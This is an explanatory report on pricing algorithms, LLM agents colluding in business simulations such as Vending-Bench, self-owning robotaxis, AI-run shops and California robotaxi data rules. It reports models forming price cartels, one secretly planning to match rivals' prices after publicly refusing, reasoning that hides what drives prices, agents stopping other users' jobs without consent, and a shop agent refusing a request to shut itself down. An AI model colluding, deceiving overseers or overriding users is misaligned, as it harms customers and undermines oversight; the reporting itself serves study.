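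The published results are mostly totals or averages for the hour, so they also cannot show whether both fleets rushed to the same shortage and then left together. Toft and colleagues could test this in the simulation with fairly little effort by adding a sudden crowd in one region, recording the idle cars there every three minutes, and comparing one operator with two. Pairing each operator with a rival from a separate training run would show how much of the calm depends on the two having learned together.

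## When pricing algorithms learn to collude

In Toft and colleagues' simulation, two operators charged less than a single operator did, but each hour began afresh, so neither could respond to the other's earlier fare cuts. Real companies compete day after day, which in theory is enough for tacit collusion, and researchers have since found pricing software that seems to learn it. Showing that the software is colluding rather than just pricing badly is harder.

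### Why a rival might not undercut

At the concert hall, the two rival operators each earn $180 a night at a $12 fare if all their cars are running. If each parks one car, the fare is $13 and each earns $182. Either can then earn $5.50 more for one night by putting its parked car back on the road.

Suppose the rival responds by running all its cars from then on. Both operators then earn $180, so the one that undercut loses $2 every night. Whether undercutting pays depends on the *discount factor*, written δ, which is the value today of a dollar that arrives in the next round. The high fare can last if:

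gain from undercutting ≤ loss per round × δ / (1 − δ)

With a gain of $5.50 and a loss of $2, the arrangement lasts only if δ is at least 0.73. Any normal company values tomorrow's dollar at more than 73 cents, so impatience is unlikely to end it.

Undercutting is more likely to pay against a slow or forgiving rival. If the rival takes ten nights to notice the extra car, δ must be at least 0.97 to deter undercutting. If it retaliates for only two nights and then parks its car again, undercutting costs at most $4 and always pays. Software that checks a competitor's fares every few minutes shortens the delay before retaliation. Personalised quotes, like those Consumer Reports found at Uber and Lyft, could lengthen it.

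The calculation shows only that the high fare can last. Running every car every night is also an equilibrium, and the calculation doesn't show how two companies would get from there to the high fare without talking.

### Calvano's experiment and its critics

Calvano and colleagues (2020) reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that software could learn to collude by trial and error. Their simulated sellers used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. In a typical version, the program keeps a table with a row for every possible combination of prices in the last round. Each row lists the estimated long-run profit for each price the program could charge next. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, and after each round it adjusts the estimate for the price it charged.

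The sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price without exchanging messages. In *Algorithmic collusion in a two-sided market*, Koirala and Laine (2024) single out as distinctive that work's finding that the programs punished a seller for deviating from the high price.

One objection was that such programs take far too long to learn. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024) ran each Q-learning simulation in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* for 500 million rounds. A company that changed its fares every two minutes, as Uber did in the Manhattan data, would need about 1,900 years to play that many rounds. The company could train the software in a simulation first, but it would have to guess how its rival's software behaves.

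*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) says a second practical barrier is that rivals may be able to exploit these programs. Chica and colleagues cite work in which a sophisticated seller was able to exploit its rival because it knew the rival used a naive version of Q-learning.

The later research that Koirala and Laine review has mixed results. Abada and Lambin argued that apparent collusion may come from programs that stop experimenting too early and get stuck on a high price. Wang used a different learning method, and prices fell to the competitive level. But Hettich replaced the table with a neural network, which learned much faster and also colluded in markets with more sellers.

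There is also some evidence from real markets. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Koirala and Laine cite a rise of almost 28% in margins where two stations competed, while Chica and colleagues put the increase at about 15%. However, we cannot tell from higher margins what the software had learned.

### How to test for collusion

Researchers often measure how far profits have moved from the competitive level towards the highest level the sellers could reach together:

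collusive level = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (fully collusive profit − competitive profit)

At the concert hall, the competitive profit is $180 for each operator. The two would earn the most, $182.25 each, by parking three cars between them. If each parks one car and earns $182, they get $2 of the possible $2.25 gain, so the collusive level is 89%, although the fare is only $1 above the competitive one.

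Outside a simulation, nobody knows the competitive profit exactly. A fare may be high without collusion, because cars are scarce, riders have no alternative or the software learned badly. The single Manhattan operator, for example, had no rival to collude with but still settled on a fare that was too high to serve its own interests.

For high prices to count as collusion, each seller must be able to earn more in the current round by cutting its price. Otherwise, the high price is already its best choice. The cut must also lose money in the long run because of how the rival responds, or the high price is a mistake that a better program would exploit.

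In a simulation, a researcher can check both by freezing the trained programs, forcing one of them to cut its price for a single round, and letting them run. The table shows the fare at the concert hall when the researcher makes one operator run all its cars on night 2:

| Rival's response | Night 1 | Night 2 | Night 3 | Night 4 | Night 5 | Night 6 | Operator's gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
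| Runs all its cars for three nights | $13 | $12.50 | $12 | $12 | $12 | $13 | −$0.50 |
| Ignores the cut | $13 | $12.50 | $13 | $13 | $13 | $13 | $5.50 |

Only the first rival deters undercutting, but the fare returns to $13 in both cases. Checking only whether the old price returns therefore does not show whether the rival punished the undercutting or ignored it.

Chica and colleagues forced one of their two companies down to the competitive price and checked whether both were back in their earlier pattern 100 rounds later. In three versions of the market, with 500 runs each, this happened in 90–93% of runs. The result is consistent with tacit collusion, as they say, but a program that ignored its rival completely could also pass this test. Some of their price paths more strongly suggest collusion, with prices taking several rounds to return to their earlier pattern after the researchers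 forced both companies down.

Another of their checks, however, makes it hard to rule out that some of the high prices were mistakes. They compared the price each program charged with its best reply to its rival's final program. The two prices were the same, or neighbours on the list of permitted prices, in only 29–50% of cases, though the errors cost little profit.

The companies in these runs also had a discount factor of only 0.05. A dollar in the next round counted for 5 cents, so retaliation was a weak threat. Even so, the collusive level averaged about 30%, compared with roughly 20% in Calvano and colleagues' simpler market at the same discount factor. Chica and colleagues suggest that setting two prices instead of one lets the programs convey more to each other. Alternatively, a larger table may be harder to learn, which would leave more errors.

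### When slow drivers made competition disappear

Koirala and Laine tried a more modern method on a market closer to ride-hailing. Two platforms served two locations with 1,500 drivers and 5,000 passengers. Each platform chose what to charge passengers and pay drivers per mile. Drivers then chose a platform, and passengers chose a platform or public transport. In the model's currency, fuel cost 5 a mile, public transport cost 10, and fares and pay had to be between 5 and 20.

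Both platforms used Proximal Policy Optimization, the reinforcement learning method that Dai and colleagues adapted for dispatch. Neither platform's software received the other's prices, only the locations of drivers and passengers and which service they had chosen. Training took about a million steps, which the researchers simulated on a desktop processor in roughly 27 minutes, a much smaller obstacle than 500 million rounds.

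The two versions of the market differed only in how fast drivers could switch platforms. In the responsive version, the share of a location's drivers on one platform could change completely in a single step. Driver pay rose until it was close to the fare, and the platforms' profits fell almost to zero. In the slow version, the share could move by at most 5 percentage points a step. Pay fell towards 5, which barely covers fuel, and the platforms kept steady profits. Koirala and Laine plot these profits but don't quantify the difference, and they don't report repeating the training to see how much the outcome varies.

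They call the second outcome collusion and recommend that regulators look first at markets that respond slowly. The recommendation is sensible, but the outcome may not be collusion. A platform that raises pay must pay its existing drivers more immediately, while new drivers arrive gradually. Low pay could therefore be each platform's best choice even if its rival never retaliated. The study compares the result with a competitive market in which drivers choose freely, but it doesn't test how one platform would respond if the other were forced to raise pay. It does show that the same software can produce very different outcomes, so an overseer could not certify a pricing algorithm as competitive without knowing the market it will work in.

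The result does not transfer directly to robotaxis, because the platforms made their profit at the expense of drivers, which robotaxis don't have. Robotaxi operators could profit at the expense of riders instead if riders were slow to change apps. Toft and colleagues' simulated riders compared both fares on every trip, whereas a real rider may open one app out of habit or because of a paid membership. A fare cut would then bring in new riders slowly, and both operators would have less reason to make one.

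### Better alternatives for riders

Chica and colleagues also varied the *outside option*, which is what customers get if they use neither company. In four versions of the market, the collusive level was at least 55% when the outside option was poor and about 30% when it was good. Most of the fall came within a narrow range of outside options, and in some versions the level rose slightly as the option improved further. A small improvement in a city's outside option could therefore reduce collusion a lot or hardly at all, depending on how good the option already is.

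For ride-hailing, Chica and colleagues recommend better public transport and more options such as electric bikes. Schröder and colleagues made a similar suggestion for drivers who switch off their apps, although the mechanism is different. Better alternatives may help riders in two ways, by reducing both the companies' market power and the share of it that the software captures.

The level was much higher when customers gained a lot from having other customers on the same service, as in online gaming. It stayed near 30% with settings meant to resemble ride-hailing, where riders benefit from more drivers but drivers compete with each other for riders. A robotaxi operator has no drivers to charge or attract, so even those settings fit it only loosely.

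Chica and colleagues also propose that regulators require a penalty in the learning software, which would cover programs that use only public prices. Whenever a company charges more than the market average, the software subtracts a multiple of the difference from its reward. In two versions where the collusive level was above 70%, a multiple of 0.2 or 0.3 lowered it to about 30%.

However, the penalty is zero if both companies charge the same high price. The penalty presumably works by making it expensive to raise a price first. It would also fall on companies with an innocent reason to charge more, such as the 65-car fleet in Toft and colleagues' Manhattan test.

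### Language models that agree on prices

Language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, do not need a long period of trial and error. As *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* points out, they can work in many settings from written instructions. In several experiments, researchers have put them in charge of a business to see how they set its prices.

The best known of these tests is Vending-Bench, run by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models. In the solo version, a model gets $500 and a vending machine, and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. Vending Times (2026) reported that the competitors in the July games could email each other under pseudonyms.

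Anthropic makes the Opus and Fable models in these games, OpenAI the GPT models, Google Gemini, Moonshot AI Kimi and xAI Grok:

| Games in 2026 | Models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 got all the others to agree to $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water |
| June | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Only Fable 5 initiated collusion |
| July | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol charged $2.14 |
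| September | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | No collusion |

Claude World gives the prices in the February cartel, which Futurism also covered. The July story comes from Reece (2026), which relays a TechCrunch article. The models were paying $1.50 a bottle, so the agreed minimum left a profit of 65 cents on each. If every customer went to the cheapest of the three machines, Sol's one-cent cut would triple its sales and raise its profit from 65 cents to $1.92 for every three customers. Sol had also promised that everyone would sell out within a couple of days, so the others had little time to retaliate.

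According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. It also recognised at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later moved towards similar schemes. An agreement that the parties keep breaking may do customers little harm, but these reports do not estimate what prices would have been without one, so the size of the harm is unknown.

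Models' willingness to collude changed from one release to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model still took part in price cartels, but less than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then reported that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. An overseer who had approved a fleet's software would have to test it again after each update.

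The September games also suggest that a model can do well without a cartel. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four and finished with an average of $10,530, about $2,400 more than Opus 5.5. But there were only four games, and none of the three models was trying to recruit the others.

These were mostly explicit agreements, so they have more in common with the drivers in the Reagan National waiting lot than with tacit collusion. Agents may need only a message channel to collude. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds, and every model tested used the channel to agree on price floors. An operator could forbid its pricing software to contact rivals, and an overseer could check the message logs.

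Neither measure would stop a model that only follows a rival's prices. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing in AI safety* describes a case in which Fable 5 turned down a cartel, writing that it would not enter any agreement to fix prices, while privately planning to match its competitors' prices.

In that case the model's private reasoning revealed the collusion, but reading a model's reasoning is not a dependable check. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) studied nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. It measured separately whether a model's written reasoning matched what drove its prices and whether the model was open about its intentions. The most collusive model was open about its intention to cooperate, but its reasoning did not match how it set prices. The model whose reasoning matched best still kept prices above the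 competitive level in both markets. An overseer who read the reasoning would therefore also have to test how the model responds to a price cut.

Koirala and Laine gave both competitors the same algorithm, as did Chica and colleagues, and many other experiments use the same setup. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that real companies use different models, instructions and information, and update their prices at different speeds. Such differences might make collusion harder to sustain. If two robotaxi operators bought their pricing software from the same supplier, that protection would be weaker.

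### Dividing a city

Robotaxi operators could also keep fares high by staying out of each other's districts. Suppose the city has two concert halls with thirty riders each, and each operator has thirty cars. If both operators send fifteen cars to each hall, the fare is $12 and each operator earns $360. If each operator takes one hall, it can leave three cars idle, charge $13.50 and earn $364.50.

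Each operator has a strong incentive to break this arrangement. If the rival keeps 27 cars running, an operator that keeps 22 cars at its own hall and sends eight to the other can earn $428 in one night. That is $63.50 more than it earns by staying away from the other hall, while a return to competition costs it only $4.50 a night. The division can last only if δ is at least 0.93 and the rival would retaliate for at least 15 nights. When each operator parked one car instead, the agreement needed a δ of 0.73 and three nights of retaliation.

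Other features of a real city make division easier. An operator can see a rival's cars on the street but may miss a discount that appears only on some riders' phones. Keeping to separate districts also saves each operator some empty driving, and riders may wait less because all the cars nearby belong to one company. An overseer should therefore not take short waits as a sign of healthy competition.

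The closest evidence from software is of markets being divided by product. *Institutional AI* (2026) set out to replicate a 2024 experiment in which companies run by language models that remembered earlier rounds came to specialise in different goods without exchanging messages. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 also proposed splitting products between vending machines. Dividing a city between vehicle fleets is harder, because a customer's trip can take a vehicle into a rival's territory.

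Of the fleet models, Toft and colleagues' came closest to showing collusion, because its two operators undercut each other in different regions, but the researchers did not test for it. A test would force one fleet to send cars into the other's territory, then check whether this made money on the first night and lost money once the rival responded. The small company in Chen and Geroliminis's model stayed out of the city centre, but this would not count as collusion, because going in would have lost it money from the start.

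## Assets that act for themselves or own themselves

A company with a fleet can raise fares by keeping some of its cars parked or out of a district, but a lone car gains nothing by doing so. This is one reason to let each car operate independently. Some people have proposed removing the owner as well as the operator.

### Cars that keep their own earnings

Mike Hearn, a former Google engineer and leading Bitcoin developer, described a car that owns itself as a thought experiment when Google still hoped to release a self-driving car by 2020. The BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?* explains that a rider would post a destination on an online marketplace, and cars would reply with prices based on their distance, fuel and software quality. The rider, or the rider's phone, would then choose a car by price, comfort and record of completed rides.

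The car keeps the fare and uses it to pay for fuel, insurance and repairs. It also hires human programmers to improve its code, tests each update on half of its pick-ups, and then keeps or drops it. Cars pool spare money to order more cars from a factory. Each new car pays them part of its profits until it has repaid its "birth loan". If a city has too many cars, some switch themselves off in long-term parking or drive to another city to find passengers. A car that goes bankrupt eventually runs out of fuel, and someone can salvage it.

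Banks might refuse the cars as customers, so Hearn suggested using bitcoin, because a digital wallet doesn't have to belong to a person or organisation. He was not trying to build any of this.

### What exists and what is only proposed

*Trustworthy Decentralized Autonomous Machines* (Castillo, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar idea into a technical design. Sensors measure traffic and wear, and AI software decides when the machine should recharge or where it should offer rides. A *blockchain*, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite, records the machine's payments and enforces its rules. A secure area of the processor can prove which program the machine ran, but not that the information the program received was true, so the design also needs services that check outside facts, such as whether a ride took place.

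Unlike Hearn's cars, these machines would still have owners. Many people could hold digital tokens, each worth a share of a machine, and vote on how to run it. According to the proposal, few holders may vote and large holders could dominate.

The paper reports no working machine of this kind. It cites about 300 projects, with more than 21 million devices, that pay people in tokens for contributing to shared infrastructure such as wireless networks and data storage. But the people who earn the tokens supply the devices. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, also proposes a system in which AI agents would hold their own assets, and says that today's agents can't. A human always has the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys. Driverless taxis, automatic fares and digital wallets all exist, but in all three of these accounts a car with no owner is still only a proposal.

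### Ten cars choosing where to wait

Cars that act for themselves may wait in the wrong places, whether or not they own themselves. Suppose ten cars can each serve one trip. In zone A, six riders will each pay $20, and in zone B, four riders will each pay $10. A single controller would send six cars to A and four to B, serving all ten riders and collecting $160 in fares.

Now suppose each car's software chooses the zone where that car can expect to earn more. If all ten cars go to A, each has a six-in-ten chance of a rider and earns $12 on average. A car that moved to B would earn only $10, and A pays each car better wherever the others go, so all ten choose A. They serve six trips for $120, while four cars sit empty in A and four riders in B get no ride.

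A higher fare in B would attract some of them. The table shows the lowest fare at which B can keep each number of cars, assuming that no riders drop out. This is what one of B's cars could earn on average by moving to A instead:

| Cars in B | Cars in A | Lowest fare that keeps them in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | $12.00 |
| 2 | 8 | $13.33 |
| 3 | 7 | $15.00 |
| 4 | 6 | $17.14 |

B therefore keeps four cars only if its fare rises to about $17.14, because a seventh car in A would earn that much on average. It would get a seventh of the $120 in fares there by taking riders from the other six cars, without adding any trips. Lowering A's fare to $11.67 would also work, since a seventh car there would then average just $10. All ten riders would travel, but the cars would take in only $110 in total.

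Hearn's marketplace could help, because ten cars bidding for six riders would undercut each other until A was no longer worth the trip. But the cars have to choose where to wait before they bid, and identical software with identical data may send them all to the same place. If each car instead had a 60% chance of going to A, exactly six would go there only a quarter of the time, and on average 8.8 of the ten riders would get a car.

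*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested whether giving each agent a different number would break such ties. Groups of nine agents, all running the same language model, could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. With the model Sol, groups averaged 6.00 jobs when the agents received no number, 5.12 when all nine received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different one. With Gemini, the averages were 5.04, 5.50 and 7.25, in the same order. A third model, Haiku, made the same choice in every condition.

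Cars already have different registration numbers, so they could use a similar rule, but it would work only if the cars followed it. At the original fares, a car assigned to B could earn $7.14 more on average by ignoring the rule.

### One agent for everyone or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared using one AI agent, the coordinator, to serve everyone with giving each person a separate agent. It used 77 scenarios where several people's requests competed for a shared resource. The separate agents could message each other in one version but not in another.

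In the computing scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted to run jobs overnight on a budget too small for all the jobs. One group of four wanted nearly three times the work its budget allowed. In the software scenarios, four people wanted their code changes accepted before a deadline. In the clinic scenarios, urgent patients needed appointments on a full calendar, so an agent had to rebook someone else's appointment.

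The table gives results for two Claude models when the separate agents could send messages. The first two rows show the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible. The clinic row shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
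|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for code changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

Without messages, the separate agents achieved only 7% and 2% in the computing scenarios. As the number of agents rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents instead acted too freely, stopping or shrinking other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so an overseer who looked only at the group's total would miss the people whose jobs had stopped.

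In a fourth set of scenarios, the agents placed a group order or made a joint booking, and one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents. The agent that completed the order or booking had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of runs it acted before reading the message. When the researchers reran Opus 5's failures and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. Self-directed cars could make a similar mistake if they set off before reading messages saying that others were already on their way.

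Separate agents sometimes did better than the coordinator. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the scores of Opus 5's separate agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's score. In the computing scenarios with four or eight users, separate agents beat the coordinator once they had a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value. These results suggest that ten separate cars could recover much of the $40 they lose in the example if they shared a dispatcher or a good rule.

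The agents in these experiments worked for users and had no income to lose by giving way. A car that must pay for its own repairs would lose money by obeying a dispatcher who sent it to zone B, unless the cars in A shared their earnings. Pooling the full $160 would give each car $16, more than the $12 it earns alone. But cars that pool their earnings also share an interest in high fares, so the pool would need oversight for the same reasons as a single large operator.

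### An AI shopkeeper and its customers

A machine that manages its own money also has to deal with people who want some of that money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a trial in which the company and Andon Labs, which runs Vending-Bench, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop could not move, but the model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. People restocked the shop. The instructions, partly reproduced in Willison's *Project Vend*, told the model to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

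The shop lost money. The model, nicknamed Claudius, raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where employees could get it free. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

Anthropic's staff could change Claudius's prices just by asking, whereas the drivers at Reagan National had to create the appearance of a shortage. Staff persuaded Claudius to give them discount codes, lower prices it had already quoted, and give away some items, including a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes for less than they had cost. After an employee pointed out that almost all eligible customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

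Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius, the AI agent running a shop, had newer models and better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item, and its instructions required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and Anthropic counts these procedures among the most effective changes.

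A second AI agent, which acted as chief executive, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it started, but refunds tripled, and it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. An operator that checked its fleet with a copy of the fleet's software could expect the same problem.

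Staff then tried less obvious tricks. One employee almost persuaded both agents to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until a colleague told them that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. In another case, Claudius accepted without evidence that a whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive, then announced that a member of staff had won the job of chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in.

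Reporters at the Wall Street Journal did more damage in their own three-week test. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* says Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own. According to the Journal's account in To Vima, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that someone had talked it into buying for "marketing purposes".

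AI models have improved a lot since then. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a 2026 test in which about 25 Fortune journalists tried to trick another of Andon Labs' agents. The agent rejected a request backed by a forged letter on hotel notepaper, but it lost track of several orders when dozens of requests came in at once.

Andon Labs has also given AI agents larger businesses to run, with weak results so far. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that a Stockholm café had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget within about a month and taken only $5,700 in sales. Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, had gone from $100,000 to $60,000 in five months, according to *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026).

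Neither business owns itself. Andon Labs' founders signed the San Francisco lease, and the company employs the shop's staff. It is also unclear how much the shop's agent decides alone. The agent writes in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* that it makes most of its daily decisions, including on prices, without human input, and takes harder questions to a "Board". But a reporter quoted by Slashdot wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp all its decisions.

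One of the Fortune journalists also asked the agent to terminate itself and hand control to a human, and it refused. The refusal was reasonable if the journalist was only a customer, because otherwise anyone could close the shop by asking. An owner can decide who may shut a machine down, but if a machine has no owner, it is unclear who makes that decision.

### Who answers for a machine without an active owner

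Fagan (2026) argues in the law article *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that existing property law can be used to find an owner for almost any autonomous AI. If people can trace the AI to its creator, Fagan would apply *accession*, the rule that gives a newborn calf to the owner of the cow. By this rule, the new cars in Hearn's scheme would belong to whoever owned the cars that paid for them. If they can't, *first possession* may apply instead, and the AI then belongs to whoever takes control of it first, as with a wild animal.

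The answer depends on where the software is running:

| Situation | Who owns it | Who pays for harm and taxes | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known creator | The creator | The creator, possibly even without being at fault | The creator, with access to the code |
| Unknown creator, private server | The server's owner | The server's owner, perhaps through insurance | The server's owner, by cutting the power or removing the drives |
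| Unknown creator, cloud service | The first to gain decrypted access | The new owner | The cloud company, if it can isolate the software, or whoever captures it |

A machine might try to avoid having a human owner by operating through a company. In the United States, a corporation's directors must be people, but a limited liability company can continue for a while after losing its last member. Under a model law for the states, such a company dissolves after 90 days by default, though Fagan notes that the company's founding agreement may be able to override this. New York allows 180 days or whatever other period the agreement sets. It is uncertain whether a court would let a company without members run indefinitely.

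Fagan insists on finding an owner partly because of tax. Suppose an owned car and an ownerless car each make a profit of $60 a day from 20 trips, but only the owned car pays tax, at a fifth of its profit. The ownerless car can charge 60 cents less per trip and still keep as much money. Ownerless cars would then displace owned ones without being any better. A company could also secretly control "ownerless" machines and collect their profits while avoiding tax and blame for accidents. Giving the AI legal personality wouldn't solve this, because the AI could hide its earnings in untraceable copies of itself.

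Unlike the software the article discusses, a car has a number plate and takes up space on a street, so the authorities can usually find it and tow it away, even if nobody can unlock its software or digital wallet. But a first-possession rule could encourage people to seize working cars whose owners were merely slow to respond. A law for vehicles would probably need a waiting period, like the one after which a restaurant may keep a wallet that a customer left behind.

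Fagan suggests that governments or charities pay a bounty to whoever captures or eliminates harmful AI that is hard to locate. Like the Citi Bike riders, people could exploit the reward, in this case by releasing untraceable machines and then catching them. To prevent this, the bounty would have to be lower than the cost of building and releasing a machine.

### Whether self-ownership would keep fares low

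Hearn hoped that self-owned cars would be cheap because programmers could limit the cars' profits to a small reserve. The cars could also be unusually easy to inspect, because a computer can prove to an outsider what software it is running, which Waymo's riders can't check today. An overseer would still have to test how the software behaves alongside other cars, since Koirala and Laine found that the same program could produce very different markets.

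Xu also argues that if millions of agents make payments worth a fraction of a cent, having a human approve each one would cost far more than the payment itself. That is a good reason to automate payments, but a car that pays its own charging bills can still have an owner who sets a spending limit.

David Bailey, a car industry expert at Aston Business School, told the BBC that big fleets would out-compete self-owned cars because fleets can buy and build more cheaply. Hearn also expected Google, Uber and Lyft to dominate. A self-owned car that kept only a small reserve would have trouble paying for a serious accident, so it would depend on its insurer. The insurer could take it off the road by withdrawing cover, at least where the law requires insurance.

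Hearn's scheme could also undermine the limit on profits. Each car tries new software on half its pick-ups and keeps whatever works better. If "better" means higher earnings, the test will favour versions that charge more or avoid poorer districts. Cars that earn more can also order more new cars, so their software would spread without anyone planning it. Because the existing cars decide how many new ones to fund, they could together keep the fleet small and fares high, even though no single car had a reason to limit supply.

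A city or a charity could own cars and limit their profits in the same way. Self-ownership would also protect the limit from a later owner who wanted to raise it, but only if nobody could change the software. In that case, nobody could correct a harmful rule either. The 2025 proposal's tokens are a compromise, since holders could vote to fix a mistake, but a few large holders could also vote to abolish the limit.

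## What regulators can see of robotaxi prices and movements

Cars without owners are still only a proposal. In California, every driverless taxi service needs permits from both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether a company's cars may drive themselves, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which decides whether they may carry passengers. The CPUC also requires a record of each trip, so California is a good place to test how much a regulator can learn about fares and empty cars.

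### A record of every trip, but not the fare

The current rules come from the CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). A company that charges fares must file a row of data for every trip and every request it did not fulfil. A company that is still testing with free rides must do the same once it passes 300 trips in a quarter.

The CPUC asks companies for the times of the request, the car's acceptance, the pickup and the drop-off. Companies must also give the zip code and census tract (a small statistical area) for the request, pickup and drop-off, the car's identification number, and the reason for any unfulfilled request. They divide each car's miles into Period 1, when the car has no passenger and no request; Period 2, when it is heading to a pickup; and Period 3, when it is carrying a passenger. Separate tables cover charging sessions and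 the total hours that cars waited between trips.

The only field about price is whether the ride had a fare at all, so a $12 trip and a $22 trip look identical.

CPUC staff could still use these rows to calculate pickup times and unfulfilled requests for each census tract, which would expose a badly served neighbourhood or a wild goose chase, in which cars spend too much time driving to distant pickups. It would be much harder to detect an operator withholding cars. If an operator parks a car from 8 to 10 p.m., the data show only a gap between one drop-off and the next request the car accepts, and no field explains the gap. The charging tables might account for some gaps, but they list sessions by charger, not by car.

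Period 1 miles have a similar weakness, because they count a car heading to where the software expects riders the same as one driving to a charger or circling the block. The data probably also leave out riders who are put off by the price. Someone who sees a $22 quote and walks to the train presumably never makes a request, so an operator could reduce its unfulfilled requests by raising its fares.

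The CPUC requires far more detail when a car gets stuck. Its 2024 decision defines a *stoppage event* as a stop from which the car cannot proceed without outside help. If the stop lasts two minutes or more, the company must report the car's exact position, when it stopped and moved again, whether it blocked a traffic lane, bike lane or crosswalk, whether a passenger was aboard, and how the company resolved the stoppage. If an operator parks a car for two hours to raise the fare, the company reports nothing about it, because the car could leave at any moment and the stop is therefore not a stoppage event.

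The data also arrive late. Companies file a month after each quarter ends, so the CPUC may not learn about a trip on 1 July until 1 November. The CPUC's *CPED Staff Proposal* (2023) would have required monthly reports, due ten days after the month ended, that included the number of cars operating each day. San Francisco supported monthly reports. Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since left California, said it would have to hire more people to produce them, and Waymo said monthly reporting was not reasonably feasible. The CPUC kept the quarterly schedule and noted that its staff can ask for data sooner if they need it.

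Fare data is therefore missing mostly because the CPUC has not asked for it. State law lets the agency inspect a carrier's accounts and records. The 2024 decision also lets staff add fields to the reporting templates, which Waymo and Cruise opposed. It is less clear whether staff could add fares without a new vote, because the decision describes such additions as refinements of categories the commissioners have already set.

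### What the public gets to see

A company can claim that part of its report is confidential. According to the CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, the company then files a second version with "REDACTED" in place of the disputed data, and the CPUC posts that version while it reviews the claim. In April 2024, the CPUC still listed Waymo's claims as under review for every quarter since spring 2022. In a decision that November, the CPUC again put off a ruling because companies had not yet had a chance to claim confidentiality for the new types of data.

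*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how Waymo cars stopped in the streets during a power cut on 20 December 2025 and blocked buses, fire engines and an ambulance. The city identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles from phone calls and staff reports. Waymo later voluntarily disclosed 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. The two counts are not directly comparable, because a quarter of the city's incidents involved more than one car and the hours differ slightly, but the city clearly missed most of the stops. It would be even less likely to notice a few cars that an operator had parked legally.

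Because Waymo claimed confidentiality, the city could not see where those stoppages happened or how long each lasted. The SFMTA wants the CPUC to reject such claims for stoppages on public roads and to list the data it will presume to be public. In 2024 Waymo, Cruise and Zoox, which builds its own driverless taxis, preferred to keep the existing procedure for claims. Waymo also warned that the public might misread data on routine stops.

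The monthly totals are public. Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles Waymo's filings, provides the figures from which the following averages and percentages can be calculated:

| Waymo in California | April–June 2025 | April–June 2026 |
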